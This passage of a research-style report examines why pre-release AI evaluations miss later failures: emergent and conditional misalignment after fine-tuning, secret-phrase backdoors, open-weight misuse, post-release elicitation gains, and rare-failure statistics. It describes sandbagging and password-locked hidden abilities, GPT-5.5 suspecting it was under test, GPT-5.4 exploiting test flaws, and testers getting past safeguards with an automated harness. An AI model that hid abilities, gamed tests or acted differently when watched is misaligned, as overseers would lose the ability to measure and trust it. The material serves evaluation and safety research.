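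The original model may contain clues about how its fine-tuned versions will fail. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's detailed alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning by looking at how the original model responded internally to the test questions. If this works for other models and datasets, a developer could tell customers before release which subjects to check after fine-tuning.

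### Countermeasures and what they miss

Training for less time can reduce the misalignment that fine-tuning causes. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model throughout training and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected runs, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. OpenAI didn't give customers intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers made each training step much smaller instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Stopping early didn't work for models trained on medical advice, because they became misaligned while they were still learning the task.

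Other countermeasures change the data:

- Further training on good examples can repair a copy. Wang and colleagues needed only a few hundred. *An Emergent Mirage* also observed a quick recovery, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the answers. Once the lengths were comparable, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.
- A provider can mix general examples into the customer's data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five safeguards for companies that offer fine-tuning. The best one added examples that an aligned model found much more predictable than a misaligned one did, or the reverse.
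- In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction to behave badly, which is absent when people use the model. The model can then associate the bad behaviour with the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant substantially reduced misalignment afterwards.

All three approaches can produce a copy that passes the usual tests but still behaves badly in particular circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the same questions included an instruction to put the answer in a code template, the rate rose to 25.0%. With that instruction, a copy trained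 on only 20% insecure code had a rate of 22.3%.

Misalignment can be triggered by a prompt's subject as well as its format. After training on a mixture of normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Further training on 10,000 good conversations did not remove this kind of conditional misalignment from the insecure-code models, and some also remained after inoculation prompting.

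These results mean that testing a fine-tuned copy with only general questions can miss failures its users will meet. Their prompts are especially likely to resemble the fine-tuning data, because the customer chose that data to suit their work.

### Kaplan's test with reasoning on and off

Most of these studies report a misalignment rate without the null test that Kaplan proposes. In his experiments, he trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same, so the copies of each model differed only in that share.

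His main test, on self-interest, measures whether a model declines opportunities to gain more access, resources or autonomy than its task requires. It has 30 questions, each worded in six ways. A second set of the same size tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and the third set is the 35 harmful requests mentioned earlier. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified the answers.

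For the null test, each copy answered everything twice. Across 40 set-ups, the two self-interest results typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant in two cases, as chance alone would predict. Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that his test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, the margin needed for an 80% chance of passing that threshold. For self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so a better grader would have helped little.

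The table compares each copy with one trained only on correct advice. A change of −10 means the share of aligned answers about self-interest fell by 10 percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training data | Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | Self-interest, Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning |
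|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights became steadily worse, and so did Llama, which doesn't reason before answering. The drop of 4.7 points at 25% harmful data could be chance, but the drops at higher percentages are far too large to be.

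Internal measurements agreed with the results from the tests run without reasoning. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, Qwen's reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. However, these readings are hard to interpret alone, because training on correct advice also moved the power-seeking reading. That shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice, yet the copy trained on correct advice did not behave worse on self-interest.

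A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate run at 75%, self-interest scores fell by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points after 256 tokens of it, or a few sentences. Kaplan found only 6 cases in 349 where the model reasoned its way to a selfish conclusion and then wrote an acceptable answer, so that doesn't explain the difference. He thinks it more likely that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect.

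Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing with it both on and off. He also warns against relying on one overall score. In his preliminary run, the average score of a fully harmful copy across seven kinds of conduct barely changed, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

The study used small models and deliberately harmful training. It did only one training run for most shares of harmful data, including the 90% at which Qwen's answers began to change, so the exact threshold is uncertain. When the model ran out of space while reasoning, the study discarded the answer and asked again, which probably hid some of the change. The questions also looked like test questions. Nobody has yet shown that reasoning hides as much in the largest models.

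### Open weights and the worst case

A hosted model's provider can withdraw a bad copy, but once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can fine-tune the model for as long as copies exist. Later fine-tuning could therefore prove an evaluation of an open model wrong at any time. The evaluation also has to account for people who deliberately train the model to do harm.

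Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared them with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time.

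The biology copy improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored below it on the other three. The cybersecurity copy improved little and stayed below o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety group concluded that even these copies did not reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats.

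Wallace and colleagues' test is much better evidence about modified copies than a test of the model as released, whose refusals would have hidden some of what it could do. It still estimates only what one team could achieve in 2025. The team says it may have fallen short of the maximum because its training data was limited and its tools were simple.

Wallace and colleagues also judged that gpt-oss added little to the danger from open models already available. This judgement should become more reliable as stronger open models appear, whereas a claim that no one can make a model dangerous becomes less certain as fine-tuning methods improve. They point out that relying on such comparisons has a weakness, because a series of releases could each add little and together reach a dangerous level.

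### Whether removing dangerous data lasts

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material, which leaves less for later fine-tuning to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

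The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Previous safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood every combination of attacks.

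O'Brien and colleagues measured durability in training steps and tokens, which can't be converted into years. Someone with more data and computing power could exceed the tested limit on the day of release, while less capable attackers might never reach it. The models they tested were also far smaller and weaker than leading ones, which may be able to infer some of the missing knowledge.

Partial removal may achieve much less. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, and found that the two performed about equally well in biology. The comparison gives no sign that the reduction helped, though it isn't a controlled experiment because the models differ in other ways.

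### Re-testing hosted copies

When a model is fine-tuned on its provider's servers, the provider can test each copy before anyone uses it and refuse to serve the ones that fail. Qi and colleagues recommended this in 2023. If providers did it thoroughly, people would no longer have to rely on the original model's evaluation to predict how the copies behave.

The provider is well placed to test a fine-tuned copy because it has the customer's training data and can write test questions that resemble it. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that such questions are necessary. The provider can also run the copy with reasoning on and off. But the tests have to be different for each customer, and reading customers' data raises privacy concerns. Qi and colleagues also warn that a malicious customer could train a copy to misbehave only in response to a secret phrase that a tester probably wouldn't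 guess.

There is little public evidence of what providers do. Qi and colleagues reported that OpenAI screened the data customers submitted for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. Screening may catch openly harmful examples, but it can't detect the loss of refusals caused by harmless ones. In 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein were still urging providers to offer customers intermediate copies of the model and tools for monitoring alignment. Neither account shows whether any provider tests how every fine-tuned model behaves, so customers should ask before relying on theirs.

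Customers can also test their own copies. Kaplan suggests fine-tuning twice, with and without the doubtful part of the data, and asking both copies and the original model the same questions. A few hundred answers from each would be enough to detect changes of 3 to 11 percentage points on tests like his, but not changes in how often rare failures occur.

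## Capabilities found after release

A model can turn out to be more capable than its evaluation suggested, even if nobody changes its weights, because users keep finding better ways to work with it. Researchers call drawing out a model's capabilities "elicitation", and users have far more time for it than testers do.

### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because some failures may come from the testers' prompts, budget or harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps.

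*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al.) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. In a test of translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability. One reasonable prompt that works therefore proves that a model has an ability, but to prove that it doesn't, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of yet.

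An evaluation score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model's successes are genuine. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.4's results at first implied about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

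### Step-by-step prompting on GPT-3

Chan's example of an ability that people found late was chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-3. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on the model reported that it could not do most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. In July, some early users got it to solve such problems by writing a dialogue in which a character worked through them one step at a time. Many of these users were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Gwern recounts in *NN Inner Monologue* that nobody had predicted the effect. In the forum discussion *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, one user recalled almost giving up several times before finding prompts that worked.

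Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the best-known research paper on the technique appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. The delay was therefore about two months for hobbyists and more than a year and a half for anyone who waited for a published measurement.

Gwern explains the effect with a simple calculation. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, and a small improvement per step becomes a large one overall.

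In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a later model in the GPT-3 family, with and without the words "Let's think step by step" before the answer. Adding the words raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K, with no change to the model's weights.

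The gain didn't extend to every subject. On a test of common sense, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, accuracy seemed to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues reworded the request for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without step-by-step reasoning. A tester who used the first wording without step-by-step reasoning would have concluded that the model could hardly do the task.

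### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that can examine images, in mid-April 2025, and within days users discovered that it could guess where a photo was taken. On 17 April, *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (Hawkins, 2025) described users identifying streets, restaurants and bars from ordinary pictures. A day later, *o3 model goes viral for spotting real-world locations* (Gülen, 2025) noted that OpenAI had announced the model earlier that week.

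The journalist Kelsey Piper made the ability famous later in the month. She gave o3 a photograph of her son on a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in California. In her account, republished as Kritik Bakis' *AI can now stalk you with just a single vacation photo* (2025), she writes that the waves, sky, sand and slope of the beach were enough for o3 to identify it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander tested o3 on old private photographs after removing any hidden location data. It correctly placed a picture of rocks and an invented flag near Gorak Shep in Nepal, but failed on a student's bedroom in California and a patch of lawn in Michigan. In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Willison (2025) reports that o3 narrowly beat a strong player over five rounds of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where pictures were taken.

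Piper had used a very long prompt. Whenever o3 made a mistake, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the advice. She reported that this greatly improved its guesses. Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, finally checked this in 2026 with 200 photographs:

| Model and prompt | Median error | Guesses within 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| o3, short prompt | 83 km | 109 of 200 |
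| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 99 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4, short prompt | 163 km | 74 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 157 km | 77 of 200 |

The photographs were public, so o3 may have seen some of them in training, but that would have helped it with either prompt. Goedecke says that nobody noticed o3's skill until two weeks after its release, but the April news reports contradict this. His measurements suggest that a plain request was enough to reveal the ability, so a pre-release test could have found it if the testers had thought to ask. His experiment took about six hours and cost $15.

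With GPT-3, by contrast, testers could have asked the right questions and still missed the ability. Adding more subjects to an evaluation helps with cases like o3's, but it doesn't help testers find the right prompt. The results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also show that developers can't assume a new model has every ability that users found in an older one.

### Early measurements of the gains

Two early projects tried to measure how much better use could improve a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted improvements on different tests into a common unit, the amount of extra training computation that would have had the same effect:

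compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from an improvement is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that scores equally well without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the tools on those tests was more than 20.

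| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Training the model to use a web browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | Unchanged |
| Letting copies of the model work as an agent | More than 10 on one programming test | About 80 times |
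| Generating 100 solutions and picking the best with a trained checker | More than 26 on one mathematics test | 200 times |

Techniques that needed extra training typically took less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model, so many people who could never afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one.

Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, had little confidence in the individual figures, and could not say how large the gains would be if several techniques were combined. The gains are also narrower than those from extra training, which usually helps with most tasks. For example, a browser that helps a model with factual questions as much as making it 13 times larger won't make it any better at writing poetry.

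In March 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a web server and answering difficult science questions. A simple program let the models run commands on a computer. The raw model, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks. The version from June 2023 completed 30%, an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

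METR then tried to raise the success rate without changing the model that proposed the actions. It added tools for browsing and editing files, rewrote the prompts, and had a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one when using the same model, so an evaluator who picked a ready-made agent program could easily have underestimated GPT-4.

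METR's results probably differ from Davidson and colleagues' figures because the two projects had different starting points. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked at what a technique added to a model that had little other help. METR started with a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and act, which left fewer easy gains. However, METR's tasks weren't specifically dangerous ones, and it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service. Both projects describe models from before developers routinely trained them to reason at length, so their figures are poor estimates of how much users could improve a model released today.

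### Harnesses and budgets in 2026

The harness still affects how well current models perform, especially in long tasks. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, does better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks that the model has to break into) when its harness uses compaction. Compaction condenses earlier work to keep the important parts as the session grows. OpenAI concluded in May 2026 that a harness without compaction would underestimate some models' capabilities.

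GPT-5.5's system card reports a 93% pass rate on these ranges, up from 73% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to the new model's persistence. A harness that didn't retain earlier steps might have hidden much of that improvement, because persistence helps little if the model has no record of what it has already tried.

Extra computation can have a similar effect. When AISI increased the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the tests did not show where it would level off. OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a result for that harness and budget, not as the limit of the model's ability.

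A low success rate can also be misleading if an attacker can keep trying. One of AISI's ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

At AISI's token limit, 20 attempts would use at most 2 billion tokens. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. The 10% estimate is based on a single success, so the true rate could easily be well above or below it. AISI's range also had no active defenders, so completing it doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

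OpenAI built a more demanding test around real software, including web browsers. The test harness let GPT-5.5 follow many lines of investigation in parallel for several days. The model found credible security flaws but never produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was below "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety policy.

That is much better evidence of inability than a failed attempt in a simple harness. But GPT-5.5 was weakest at deciding which flaws deserved more effort, and a skilled human partner might make those decisions for it. The test is therefore better evidence of what GPT-5.5 could do alone than of what an expert could do with it.

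People who want to misuse a model can build harnesses too. AISI's testers found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, then used OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout long sessions.

These findings create a conflict between comparing models fairly, which requires giving them all the same harness, and finding out how capable one model is, which requires the harness that suits it best. OpenAI now asks outside testers to run its models through Codex at least once, since many users will work with them that way. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, switching the harness to Anthropic's Claude Code changed both the scores and the cost.

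### Working out when a safety margin runs out

Testers can allow for capabilities discovered later by adding a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer, and propose that developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60% on a hacking test would need stronger safeguards. On 1 August 2026, testers measure a score of 42%, which leaves a margin of 18 percentage points. If better prompts and harnesses raise the score by a steady amount each month, the margin lasts for:

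months = (threshold − measured score) / assumed monthly gain

At 1.5 points per month, it lasts 12 months. The next table shows how much the date changes with the assumed rate. The first row spreads METR's 8-point gain over a year because METR's four versions of the agent represented roughly a year of work.

| Assumed monthly gain | Months until the margin is gone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 points | 27 | 1 November 2028 |
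| 1.5 points | 12 | 1 August 2027 |
| 3 points | 6 | 1 February 2027 |

The period starts on the day of the test, so if the company releases the model on 1 October 2026, users have it for only ten months before the margin in the middle row runs out. The measured score is also uncertain. If the true score could be 48%, a cautious developer would start from 48%, and at 1.5 points per month the margin would run out on 1 April 2027.

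Discoveries often raise scores in jumps rather than by a steady amount each month. Step-by-step prompting raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K by 30 points. A jump of that size would use up the whole margin on the day people learned the technique. To allow for one such jump, a developer would have to add 30 points to the measured 42%, which gives 72%. That is above the threshold, so the safeguards would have to be in place at release.

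### Whether the gap is shrinking

The right allowance depends on how much is left to discover, and researchers disagree about that. Some think the gap between what models show and what they could do has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This should already have brought out most of the easily reached skills. For example, a model trained to reason before answering has little to gain from being told to think step by step.

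On this view, using far more computation on each answer would still help, but it would be expensive. One researcher guessed that it might give people access to abilities that models would otherwise reach 6 to 12 months later.

Others expect that large gains are still to be found on tasks whose results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a computer program is much easier to score than the management of a business. Claude did badly when Anthropic had it run a small shop, but the company thought better prompts and easier-to-use business tools could probably fix many of the mistakes. Developers have also put far more work into harnesses for programming than into harnesses for this kind of job. People who expect more discoveries add that the lack of obvious ideas today is little evidence that none remain, since few users of GPT-3 could have listed current techniques.

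Sceptics reply that current models often fail because they aren't intelligent enough for the task, for example when they can't fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code. They also object that detailed instructions written for one task supply part of the solution. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of a dictionary.

One proposed compromise is to measure a model's performance on the kinds of tasks it was trained on, then assume that someone could get it to do equally well on messier tasks of the same difficulty. This estimate is cautious, but evaluators still have to decide which tasks are equally difficult.

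AISI found that a larger budget alone improved performance substantially, which suggests that there is still much to gain even on tasks where success is easy to check. The results don't establish how much can still be gained at a fixed budget, where the case for a shrinking gap is strongest.

Part of the dispute is whether a better harness would improve performance more than waiting six months for the next model, which matters to a developer deciding where to invest. For someone relying on an old evaluation, a harness that adds six months' worth of progress could push the model past the safety margin, even if a new model would have added more.

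### Testers who stand in for attackers

Testers can't imitate everyone who will ever use a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that testers can set an upper limit on what users will achieve with the model only if they are at least as capable as the users they represent.

Redwood gives the example of a red team (testers who act as attackers) with 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might use the model, and its members are probably more skilled. It can't match the whole community of people who improve open models, but when that community publishes a better harness or training method, the red team can use it as easily as a terrorist can.

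The limit therefore holds only for the methods available at the time of the test. Redwood suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short, stable periods and testing again as methods improve. This approach works only if the model stays on the developer's servers, where they can restrict it if a new test gives a worse result.

### Abilities that a model hides

A model may also do worse in a test than in real use. It might deliberately hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, or do badly because it imitates how a human would approach the task. Redwood Research considers whether testers can overcome this underperformance by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task.

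Training to stop a model from holding back must include examples of the kinds of task on which it does so. If testers have ten dangerous tasks, they might train on five and test on the other five. If the model holds back only on secretly cooperating with other AI systems, and that is one of the five test tasks, the training may never correct it. The training must also reward the model's best work, which is difficult if the examples come from people and the model's best strategy is one that no person would use. In one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.

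Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models so that they would know what fine-tuning should recover. They trained a programming model with 7 billion parameters to work normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They built similar models for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code. Then they tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

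For tasks that required long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one type of problem also recovered ability on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many examples they saw. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of that ability if the testers could recognise good answers and the locked model's first attempts were not too poor.

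Other researchers later hid models' abilities more thoroughly. Prompting could still recover the answers to multiple-choice questions about weapons, but for programming, only fine-tuning and training the model not to refuse recovered the hidden ability. Testers who can use only a model's ordinary interface should therefore be much less confident that they have found its limits.

These experiments support fine-tuning as a way to find abilities that people can already demonstrate. They are weaker evidence about a model that exceeds its testers, who would have no good examples to train it on. The researchers also knew how well each model should perform because they had set the password themselves. Nobody knows a real model's full ability, so testers can't tell how much of it they have missed.

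Before GPT-5.5 was released, Apollo Research tested whether it would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when given a reason to score badly, such as that a high score might lead the developer to block its deployment or remove some of its knowledge. In a task where it had an incentive to score below 50%, the model scored 99.6%. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks.

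However, in 52% of the samples with that incentive, the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the samples without it. If the model answered honestly because of that suspicion, it might still hold back in a test it did not recognise.

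## Rare failures and the scale of use

A prediction that a model will never fail in some way becomes less likely to hold as use grows, even if neither the model nor its users change. A test that finds no such failure shows only that the failure is probably rarer than some limit, and a busy service may soon produce enough responses for a failure that rare to occur.

### The rule of three

Imagine that testers give a model 100,000 prompts, chosen at random from ordinary use, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

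(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small rates, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p = 3 / n

If a model has no failures in n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 failures in 100,000 responses. A service with 10 million uses a day could have 300 failures a day at that rate. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million responses without a failure, which is three days of the service's traffic.

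The true rate may be far below the limit. But the calculation also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000.

### The chance that a clean record continues

A buyer may want to know the chance that the model will get through its next m uses without failing. This depends on a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Averaged over all these rates, the chance of n clean responses in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a model with n clean tests stays clean for m more uses:

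(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 1. Williams and colleagues added ½ to each count of misbehaviour in their forecasts because of this prior. With it, the chance is about √(n / (n + m)). The table gives the results of both formulas for a model with 100,000 clean tests.

| Further uses | Time this takes at 10 million uses a day | Chance of no failure, uniform prior | Chance of no failure, Jeffreys' prior |
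|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 14 minutes | 50% | 71% |
| 900,000 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 10% | 32% |
| 10 million | 1 day | 1% | 10% |
| 300 million | 30 days | 0.03% | 1.8% |

A pilot project with 1,000 uses a day would take 100 days to reach the 100,000 uses in the first row. For the large service's first full day, the estimate changes by a factor of ten depending on which prior is used, and the test results can't show which prior is right.

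Both priors assume that the model will fail eventually. Someone who initially gave a 50% chance that the failure was impossible, and otherwise had a uniform prior, would now be 99.999% confident of never seeing one. That starting belief may be reasonable when the served system rules out the failure, such as sending an email from a product with no email tool. It is hard to justify for what a language model might write, because the model normally picks each token at random and gives even unsuitable tokens a small probability.

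### Littlewood and Strigini on safety-critical software

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and nuclear reactors. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that software met such a standard. They measured exposure in hours and started with an observer who knew nothing about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of t more is

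t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run without failure for a given time therefore has a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failure. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, someone would first have to test it for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure.

Their general formula raises a similar fraction to a power that represents the observer's prior beliefs. A power of 1 matches the uniform prior above, and a power of ½ matches Jeffreys'. Strong prior beliefs can make up for a short test, but the result then depends almost entirely on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only 1,000 hours. The observer must already believe the chance is nearly 50% before the test begins.

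A developer's past record could support such a belief, but only weakly. After n successes in n projects, an observer with a uniform prior would expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). If a company's last five models all met a safety target, the next would have a 6 in 7 chance, or 86%, of meeting it. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the previous five.

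Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common ones show up first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the system's earlier record of running without failures no longer fully applies. The same is true when a provider updates an AI model.

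In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper. They said that its basic message still held, but that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, which shifts the doubt to whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct. AI evaluation has reached this point too. OpenAI could generate hundreds of thousands of simulated replies, but its worst forecasts came mainly from an unrealistic test environment.

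### OpenAI's threshold for unknown misbehaviour

The rule of three applies when testers know which failure they are looking for. Williams and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-5.4 had developed any kind of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, so they audited a sample of about 700,000 real conversations after its release.

An audit can easily overlook a single strange reply. The team assumed that its audit would catch every new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times. It allowed for up to 10 new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The detection threshold is the rate at which

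chance of fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 conversations = 0.5%

This is 2.86 in 100,000, a rate that would produce an average of 20 cases in the sample. If the graders were looking for one known failure and never missed it, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 in 100,000 from the same sample. Searching for unknown problems therefore made the limit almost seven times higher.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. But at 10 million conversations a day, a misbehaviour just below the audit's detection threshold could occur about 285 times a day. That threshold depends on the assumption that the audit catches everything that appears 10 times. The evidence for this assumption is limited, as the team acknowledges, because the one new misbehaviour its method is known to detect, calculator hacking, was fairly common.

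Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, but it would happen about once a day on a service with 10 million conversations a day.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Measuring a rare failure by plain sampling takes a huge number of responses. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million would take about 10 million responses.

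Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before any occur. A prompt that produced a safe reply today might produce a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts, and their method uses these small probabilities:

1. Collect a sample of prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance p that the model responds with the behaviour. Testers can generate many replies to each prompt, or more cheaply read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.
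3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line.
5. Fit the line and extend it to rarer prompts. The score it reaches at 1 prompt in 100,000 is the forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts.

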